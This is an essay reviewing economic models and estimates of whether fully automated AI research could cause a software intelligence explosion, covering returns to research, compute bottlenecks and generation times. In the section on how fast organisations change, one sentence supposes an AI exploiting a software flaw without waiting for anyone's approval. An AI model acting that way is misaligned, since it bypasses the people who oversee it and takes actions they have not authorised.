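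However, chip density did keep doubling, because companies hired more researchers. A data centre can add AI researchers much faster than universities can train human ones, so progress need not slow as problems get harder, provided the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The easy period Dirac remembered began when a new theory, quantum mechanics, opened up many problems at once. An AI that found a similar theory, or invented a new kind of instrument, could start another.

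Mukunda's other main example is the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. This shows how much industry an idea may need, but budget share is a poor measure of what the thinking was worth. The plants would have been useless without a design for the bomb, and people had to invent the plants too. Greater intelligence might have found a cheaper way to make the material, but a bomb would still have needed it.

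### Novices in a laboratory

Someone can have the instructions for an experiment and still be unable to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without a teacher. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

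Only four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing human cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this could also have been chance.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Their best estimate from all the tasks pooled together was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge benefit but weak evidence against a modest one.

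Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Over time, the people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. The researchers had thought that growing cells depended on skills people usually pick up from a mentor, but more people than expected learned to do it without AI or a teacher.

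The trial ended in August 2025. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model that participants could use, arrived two weeks before the end and scores 24 points lower on the ECI than Claude Fable 5.2. Novices are also an odd choice to carry out an AI's experiments. Amodei imagines an AI that runs a laboratory as a professor does, by telling trained people or robots which experiments to perform. An experienced technician could spot many of the mistakes that misled the novices. Hong and colleagues didn't test such a partnership, so their results don't show how much it could achieve.

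### How fast organisations change

A treatment that works helps no one until hospitals use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Teslo describes KJ, a baby whom doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. The scientists know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing costs, which are high partly because of regulation, stand in the way.

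Organisations are sometimes right to be cautious about adopting promising AI systems, because some will fail in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

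Faster work at one stage can also create a backlog at another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that one of the company's models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, faster than the people responsible for the software could fix them. Anthropic expects human review to slow its own programming in the same way if AI writes code faster than people can read it.

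Kapoor and colleagues don't think these delays settle the matter. They criticise people who point to clinical trials without asking whether computer simulations or better rules could make the trials faster. An AI might help answer that question, but governments would still have to agree to the changes.

Slow institutions are a better objection to forecasts of rapid social change than to the original argument. An AI could outthink every specialist even if hospitals ignored its advice. Institutions also affect the growth claim less than they affect medicine, because an AI company can adopt a new research method without asking a regulator, and its experiments require computing time rather than patients. And institutions slow down only those who go through them. Amodei assumes that an AI with good aims would respect the law and people's wishes, but an AI could exploit a software flaw without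 waiting for anyone's approval.

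## A mathematical model of AI improving AI

Each improvement to an AI lets it do more research, but also leaves fewer easy improvements to make. The growth claim is true only if the extra research keeps outweighing the extra difficulty for long enough. Economists compare the two with a formula they devised for technology in general and now apply to AI.

### Chalmers and Yudkowsky

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers based his case for an intelligence explosion on his "proportionality thesis", which holds that when designers become more intelligent, the systems they can design become more intelligent in proportion. If each AI can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 50 generations the newest AI will be about 117 times as intelligent as the first. Without proportional gains, the improvements could shrink so quickly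 that the total gain stays small.

The thesis doesn't include how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, the 117-fold gain takes 50 years, and growth is merely exponential, like compound interest at 10%. The thesis also needs a scale on which one mind can be 10% more intelligent than another, and nobody has such a scale. Most later models avoid this problem by replacing intelligence with a measure of how efficiently AI software uses its chips.

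*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI can work on getting faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more work. Yudkowsky called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compared the process to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on the return from each cycle.

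Yudkowsky set out arguments for low, moderate and high returns. Returns might be very low if results grow only with the logarithm of effort. A million units of work would then produce an improvement of 6 units (in base 10), and reinvesting those 6 would add almost nothing. Moderate returns would fit the history of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. He used human evolution to argue for high returns. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the previous big step, and people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains. He admitted that this account of evolution was very simplified. His main aim was to get other people to write their assumptions down as equations.

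### The standard model

The equation most of them now use comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995. (He is not the Benjamin Jones who studied the burden of knowledge.) Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. A doubles when engineers find a way to do the same work with half the computing. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then A grows at the rate

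g = c · L^λ · A^(−β),

where c is a constant.

The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers, because some of them make the same discoveries or get in each other's way. The exponent β captures ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same researchers produce.

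With human researchers, steady growth requires more and more people. To keep g constant, L^λ has to rise in step with A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β.

On such a path, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional way to infer from past growth whether an intelligence explosion would occur.

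Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L, with a new constant, gives

g = c′ · A^λ · A^(−β) = c′ · A^(λ−β).

If r is below 1, β is larger than λ, and the growth rate falls as the software improves, so progress continues but keeps slowing. If r is exactly 1, the extra labour and the extra difficulty cancel, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with every improvement. This could produce a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms, data and code alone.

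We can safely infer that an AI that is "twice as efficient" provides "twice the labour" only when the improvement reduces the compute needed to run each copy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that an improvement might make the AI more capable while leaving the number of copies the same. They still assume that labour grows in proportion, but call this "potentially questionable". The assumption could underestimate the growth in labour, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

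### Doubling times above and below the threshold

Let λ be 1, so that β is 1/r. At r = 1.2, β is 0.833, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 0.833), or about 1.12, and the next doubling takes 1/1.12, or 0.89, times as long as the one before. At r = 1.9, β is 0.526, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.39, and the next takes 0.72 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

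| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months | No finite total |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months | No finite total |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 10 days | 20.6 months | 21.4 months |

Infinitely many doublings can fit into 55 months because each is shorter than the last by the same factor. Let q be the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's, and let S be the total time, measured in first doublings. After the first doubling, the remaining ones form the same series scaled by q, so S = 1 + qS, which gives S = 1/(1 − q). At r = 1.2, S is about 9.2, and the first doubling takes 6 months, so the total is about 55 months. If q is 1 or more, the doublings don't get shorter, and the total time has no limit.

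The formula therefore gives infinitely efficient software on a particular date, a result mathematicians call a singularity. Software can't become infinitely efficient, because a fixed stock of chips performs a finite number of operations per second and any useful task needs at least one. Chan and colleagues conclude that r must eventually fall below 1. The formula would probably go wrong well before then. At r = 1.9, the thirtieth doubling would take about 19 minutes, whereas training a leading model can now take three months or more.

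But AI progress could speed up enormously without approaching infinity. For growth to become ten times as fast, A^(λ−β) has to rise tenfold. With λ still equal to 1, this requires software a million times as efficient as at the start if r = 1.2, but only about 130 times as efficient if r = 1.9. A value of r slightly above 1 therefore supports the growth claim much less than it seems to, because r would have to stay at that level while efficiency improved a millionfold.

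The pace also depends on λ, not just on r. Chan and colleagues give an example where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. With the same r but λ = 1, it would take 82% as long. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Many economists would find this surprising for a workforce of millions.

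### Eth and Davidson on full automation

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply the standard model to an AI that can do every part of AI research. They distinguish a jump in speed when such an AI arrives from any acceleration afterwards. The jump would happen because a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

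Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing capacity to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The company can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. The estimate uses all of the company's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers, and assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

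Because of this jump, automation would matter even if r were below 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and automation multiplies research labour by 100. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast. If β is 0.625, then r is 0.8 and progress slows from then on, but it doesn't return to its old pace until software is 100 million times as efficient. If efficiency was doubling every six months before automation, reaching that level would take about five years. At the old pace, software would have become only about 1,300 times as efficient in the same period.

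To assess whether progress would accelerate after the jump, Eth and Davidson compare the rate of software progress with the growth in human research effort behind it, and conclude that r is probably above 1. They also discuss two obstacles that the formula leaves out. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and training each new generation takes months. They respond that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so the delays could shrink too. This is plausible for a while, but it doesn't show that the delays can keep shrinking as fast as the formula requires.

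The formula also lets a company replace time with labour without limit. With λ = 1, a million researchers working for a day achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand days. But the million researchers can't build on results that take longer than a day to get. Economists have mostly tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues note, so the models may fail for workforces that double every few weeks.

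### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the evidence for an intelligence explosion is far too weak. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might approach the human level. But he disputes that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, through growth that keeps accelerating.

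Thorstad begins by arguing that growth often accelerates for a while, but that acceleration through many orders of magnitude would be extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. A model published in 1960 fitted past population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The world has about 8 billion people. Thorstad is right, but not everyone he criticises needs an extraordinary amount of growth. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress in months or less, which requires less growth than he has in mind.

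Thorstad then compares research with fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. His examples include the falling number of new drugs per dollar of research and the 18-fold increase in effort that kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling from 1971 to 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same shortage of easy ideas, and that even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

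The standard model already includes this decline in research productivity, as β. Thorstad knows that some defenders of an explosion allow for it, but because labour compounds too, a positive β doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen. His own example of computer chips shows that a field can have steeply falling research productivity and still be far above the threshold. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, while an 18-fold increase in effort is only about 4.2 doublings, so r was about 5. This doesn't mean that chip research was about to explode, because better chips didn't automatically become extra chip researchers. The figure for effort also reflects spending on equipment, and r would be lower for labour alone.

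Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power gave only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

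Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why such comparisons can mislead. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, whatever the player's starting rating. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds of winning, and neither scale is the true one. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it supports his complaint that people who predict explosive growth in intelligence should say what they are measuring. The standard model measures efficiency, so it really describes what Ord calls a "labour explosion".

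Thorstad also cites physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes chips overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. A software intelligence explosion wouldn't need better chips to start, but the limited capacity of existing chips would still restrict how far it could go.

His remaining reason is bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, any steps that AI can't speed up will limit how fast it can improve itself. Standard models that begin with full automation exclude this problem by assumption.

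Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were plentiful. He also argues that the comparison treats intelligence as the same thing as skill at design, although many of Turing's equally intelligent contemporaries designed no computers.

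Bostrom modelled an AI's rate of improvement as the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In one of his examples, recalcitrance falls as the AI becomes more intelligent, and intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. He based this on Moore's law, assuming that computers had kept doubling in power with roughly constant effort. But the effort grew 18-fold, so recalcitrance was rising. Thorstad's objection defeats that example but not the standard model, in which improvements can get harder as long as labour grows fast enough to make up for it.

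Thorstad's best point is that fast growth today is weak evidence about growth many orders of magnitude later. Even if we had measured r perfectly over the last ten years, it might fall below 1 next year. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a finite period can confirm or rule out a singularity.

### Ord on the time each generation takes

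The standard model treats self-improvement as continuous, as if every gain helped with research as soon as somebody found it. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new version before using it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose each generation takes three months and squares the AI's ability, starting from 2. Ability goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion after 15 months. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite on every date, because only four generations fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generations get shorter but never take less than a day.

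Now suppose that each generation adds only 1 to the AI's ability, but the generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, each half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations fit into a year, so ability becomes infinite by the end of it. Ord proves that this kind of model reaches a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and ability grows without limit. Generation times can therefore keep shrinking without producing a singularity. If they are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total takes more than 12,000 generations to pass ten years, but it has no upper limit.

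The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had used shrinking generations in 1985. In his model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. (The model ignores the growing difficulty of the work and the time needed to build the machines.)

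Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a better program around a model may take seconds, but the program is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and improving it alone would soon stop helping. He suggests that growth might speed up while AI replaces slow human work, then settle into much faster exponential growth once generations are as short as they can be, and finally level off.

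He doesn't estimate how short generations could become, so his model gives no forecast. It also doesn't rule out rapid progress. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never rose again, there would be no singularity, but companies would still make a decade of progress every year.

### Capability and efficiency

The standard model adds all research labour together. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this treats a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students as equal to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

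Improving efficiency alone eventually stops working, because people still have to do the other tasks. If the AI can do a share α of the tasks, then however fast it works, total research can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is 0, no substitution is possible, and the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law. With 10% of tasks left for people, research can be at most ten times what the people could do alone. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. So the importance of a bottleneck depends heavily on whether researchers can work around it.

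Improving capability alone also fails, because it doesn't increase the amount of work the chips can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of 2,000 more. Teaching the AI new tasks lets the company use those chips in more places, but it can never get more than 3,000 researchers' worth of work. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, this fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress.

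Let the share of tasks that only people can do shrink in proportion to A^(−μ), and let efficiency grow in proportion to A^η. Tadepalli proves that a software intelligence explosion requires both of these numbers to be above 1:

- returns to efficiency, λη/β
- returns to capability, λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When η is 1, the returns to efficiency equal r in the standard model. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. However, AI never has to automate research completely. Tadepalli's model always leaves some work for people, and an explosion can still happen if that work shrinks quickly enough.

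Tadepalli tried 200,000 combinations of plausible values based on recent AI progress, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% probability of an explosion, because the result depends on rough data and on the model being right. The model includes the computing needed to run AI researchers but not the computing needed for their experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck. It also can't represent full automation, and an AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue counts only as more efficient.

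### Hard tasks and other feedback loops

A bottleneck limits the speed of research at any moment, but the limit rises as AI learns to do more of the work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

They also allow progress in one field to help another, and higher output to pay for more research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain the resulting condition with a grid of numbers showing how strongly each input speeds up the others. Suppose that improving software by 1% increases the amount by which software improves each year by 0.8%, and the amount by which chips improve by 0.3%. Suppose that improving chips by 1% has the same effects in reverse. Neither field could sustain an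 acceleration alone, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, their yearly improvements each rise by 1.1%, and growth speeds up. (In mathematical terms, the grid's largest eigenvalue is 1.1, and the threshold is 1.)

In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. A singularity in these models marks the point where the equations stop describing the world. The result depends on how quickly AI takes over the hard tasks, and Chan and colleagues say nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard or how much they will slow progress.

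The loops that include hardware may be stronger, but they take longer, because a chip factory takes years to build while a company can use better software almost immediately. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gave odds, based on judgement rather than measurement, of about 50% that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

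### Fast growth and final ability

A high growth rate doesn't imply a high final level. Suppose one AI has an r of 1.9 but can become at most 100 times as efficient as it was at the start, while another has an r of 0.8 and could become a million times as efficient. For both, let λ be 1 and the first doubling of efficiency take six months. The AI with the higher r reaches its limit in 19 months. The other takes about 82 years to reach its limit, but ends up 10,000 times as efficient as the first.

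The formula doesn't determine where the limit is, but Ord lists several reasons growth might stop. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and couldn't predict every chaotic system. The best possible neural network might be much worse than a kind of program nobody has invented, and the best silicon chip might be far from what physics allows. Training data might lack the information needed for certain skills. Or the first self-improving AI might have a flaw that it and its successors never fix. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

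Some parts of AI development also have little room left for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, which can at most become twice as efficient. They expect AI to help more with some parts of AI research than with others, which could cause short "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from $2 million to $1.01 million, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Further work on the cheaper process can save at most another $10,000.

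Even an infinite score might not reflect a large gain in ability. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI works before making a mistake. If its error rate on some kind of task falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, it can do 100 times as many tasks between mistakes, but its success rate rises only from 99% to 99.99%. If it stops making mistakes on those tasks altogether, the average time becomes infinite, but it may still be unable to do other tasks.

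The skills needed for AI research could also improve faster than other skills. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy but don't feed back into AI research. An AI can often test a new algorithm within hours and learn from the result, so it might become superhuman at designing algorithms while improving much more slowly at medicine, where good data are scarcer. Such an AI could help to build successors that catch up in medicine, but the equation for r doesn't imply that they would.

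## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Nobody has yet seen AI do all of AI research, so economists estimate r, the returns to research effort, from what human researchers have achieved. They need to know how fast software improved and how fast the research effort behind it grew. AI companies don't publish either figure in full, so the estimates rely on substitutes such as the number of papers. The best-known estimates are somewhat above 1, the level above which fully automated research would speed up. But a plausible correction for the chips that researchers need would bring them all below 1.

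### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones (who devised the standard model) and colleagues treat a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Keeping chip density growing at the same rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so their average productivity fell by about 6.5% a year, or by half every ten years.

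Bloom and colleagues found the same decline "everywhere we look", but r for chips was still about 5. Researchers have to estimate r for AI in the same way, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, but they have worse data.

### Counting papers

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured software quality by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. If matching last year's performance takes a third as much computing this year, software quality has tripled. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a public database that labels research by subject.

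For each area they had only an average rate of improvement, and many pairs of λ and β fit a single average. They therefore started with vague assumptions about both exponents and used Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely different values were. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals, which are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two areas. These results suggest that r is above 1, but in two of the three areas the intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

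Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort, partly because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting only language papers would miss that research, but adding all vision papers would include many that never helped language models.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort at OpenAI from late 2022. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted computing growth at two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, which gave growth in total effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where research probably grew more slowly. Including that research would lower the growth in effort and so raise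 r.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues turned the estimates based on papers into a projection. They used the averages for the three areas, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and assumed that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the start. If AI did all the research, r stayed the same and no other limit appeared, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today and software would be about 360 times as efficient.

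The 17 months begin when AI can do all of AI research. The projection doesn't include the immediate jump in speed from having many more researchers, so in that respect it is cautious. But Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic and say their data can't determine the two exponents separately. The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Efficiency by then, relative to the start |
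|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Never | – |
| 1.07 | 91 months | 2 quadrillion times |
| 1.2 | 37 months | 1 million times |
| 1.39 | 23 months | 3,700 times |
| 1.9 | 14 months | 130 times |
| 3.21 | 11 months | 28 times |

An r of 1.07 is technically enough for an explosion, but software may not be able to become two quadrillion times as efficient on a fixed stock of chips.

These figures assume that every doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. Ord describes an alternative in which every doubling adds the same amount to the growth rate. Growth is still faster than exponential in that case but never reaches a singularity. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the first doubling raises the growth rate by 31%. If each later doubling added only another 31% of the original rate, a tenfold speed-up would take about 38 months instead of 17. An average rate of past progress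 can't show which assumption is right.

### What "equivalent to a researcher" means

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They equate a researcher's working day with 500,000 tokens, a figure from a test in which models attempted AI research tasks for up to eight hours. It counts what the models wrote, whether or not they finished what a person would have done. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents each wrote about 1.2 million tokens every eight hours. At that rate, the same chips could run the equivalent of about 8 million researchers, which is within the estimate's tenfold margin of error.

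The workforce would consist of "top" researchers only if the AI matched them. Chan and colleagues assume it does for the sake of the calculation, but note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete. Cunningham and colleagues use older research to estimate that one more point on the ECI is worth as much as running roughly 16% to 35% more copies. They warn that the estimate combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

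Each new researcher would also have very little computing power for experiments. Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers and each can use its experimental chips for an hour a day. If 20 million AI researchers shared the same chips equally, each would get 0.9 seconds a day. They would have to choose their experiments much more carefully, or most of them would have to do work that doesn't need experiments.

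The workforce could grow quickly after that. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If the number of copies grew at the same rate, it would increase a hundredfold in eight months to two years. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. However, part of the fall in price came from better chips, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without further chip improvements.

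### Whether researchers can replace chips

Tadepalli's σ, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, can also measure how easily researchers replace chips. If σ is below 1, extra researchers help only up to a limit. The table gives total research effort relative to its present level, assuming that the number of chips stays fixed and that researchers and chips start out equally important.

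| σ | Twice as many researchers | 100 times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, when labour doubles in price relative to computing, companies use about six times as much computing per researcher. On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

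A second estimate measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing itself became cheaper. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't easily use researchers instead. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is in fact close to zero, a million AI researchers with no extra chips would achieve almost nothing more than the existing staff.

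More efficient software wouldn't let a company run more experiments if those experiments had to grow with its largest models. Suppose a company has enough chips for one full-size training run and three full-size tests. If its software becomes twice as efficient, both the final model and the tests improve, but the company can still run only three tests. Last year's experiments would take less computing power, but that helps only if researchers can still learn what they need from them.

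The estimates come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, because they had a reported ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how they calculated the price of computing. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold, though not significantly.

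Tom Davidson's blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of 0.83, at which unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A reader objected that the ratio of researchers to chips has already varied enormously, so if neither could replace the other, one should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Davidson wrote in the discussion of the post that he found this persuasive and that σ is probably higher than 0.83. But he thought the objection was weaker if researchers need to run experiments at close to full scale.

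Even a σ of 1 would greatly reduce r. If computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises total effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide r by three, so their central estimates would fall to between 0.4 and 0.63. With the exponents in Chan and colleagues' projection, progress would then slow from the start. The first doubling would still take 4.5 months, but the fifth would take about 20 months.

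### Gains that depended on bigger computers

An r estimated from the past may also be too high because AI companies were adding chips the whole time. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of this gain. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements mattered very little. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they couldn't test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

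Much of the remainder came from the transformer, a design introduced in 2017 that helps large models more than small ones. It can process all the words in a passage at once, and it gradually replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads words in order. In the experiments, reaching a low standard of accuracy took 7.9 times as much computing with an LSTM as with a transformer, and reaching a higher standard took 29 times as much. If the trend continued up to the size of the training runs of 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer would have made those runs 352 times as efficient.

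Another 3.7-fold gain came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. However, the 352-fold figure is extrapolated from tiny models. The training runs of 2023 used about a million times as much computing as the smallest ones in their analysis.

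A developer who had used only small computers since 2012 would have gained less than 100-fold from better algorithms. Counting only those gains would lower the estimate of r for language models from 1.9 to below 0.9. But a developer who already had 2023's computers in 2012 would have gained thousands-fold, because the transformer would have been fully useful as soon as someone invented it. An AI company that stopped adding chips today would get the full benefit of any new idea that works at its current scale, but could not use ideas that need a larger one. We don't know how many ideas of each kind there are.

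Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found ideas suited to large computers because they expected to have larger computers. If the number of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have a reason to look for ways to use existing chips better. University researchers, who have much less computing power than companies, already do some of this.

The same history bears on whether small experiments are a good enough guide. The transformer was already better in small models, so small experiments would have identified the right design even though they understated its advantage. But the earlier, worse advice about balancing text and model size came from a 2020 study that relied on models that were too small. Chan and colleagues cite this study and the 2022 study that corrected it as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models. Researchers can do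 this, but correcting the 2020 advice was worth a factor of 3.7.

### Limits on working in parallel

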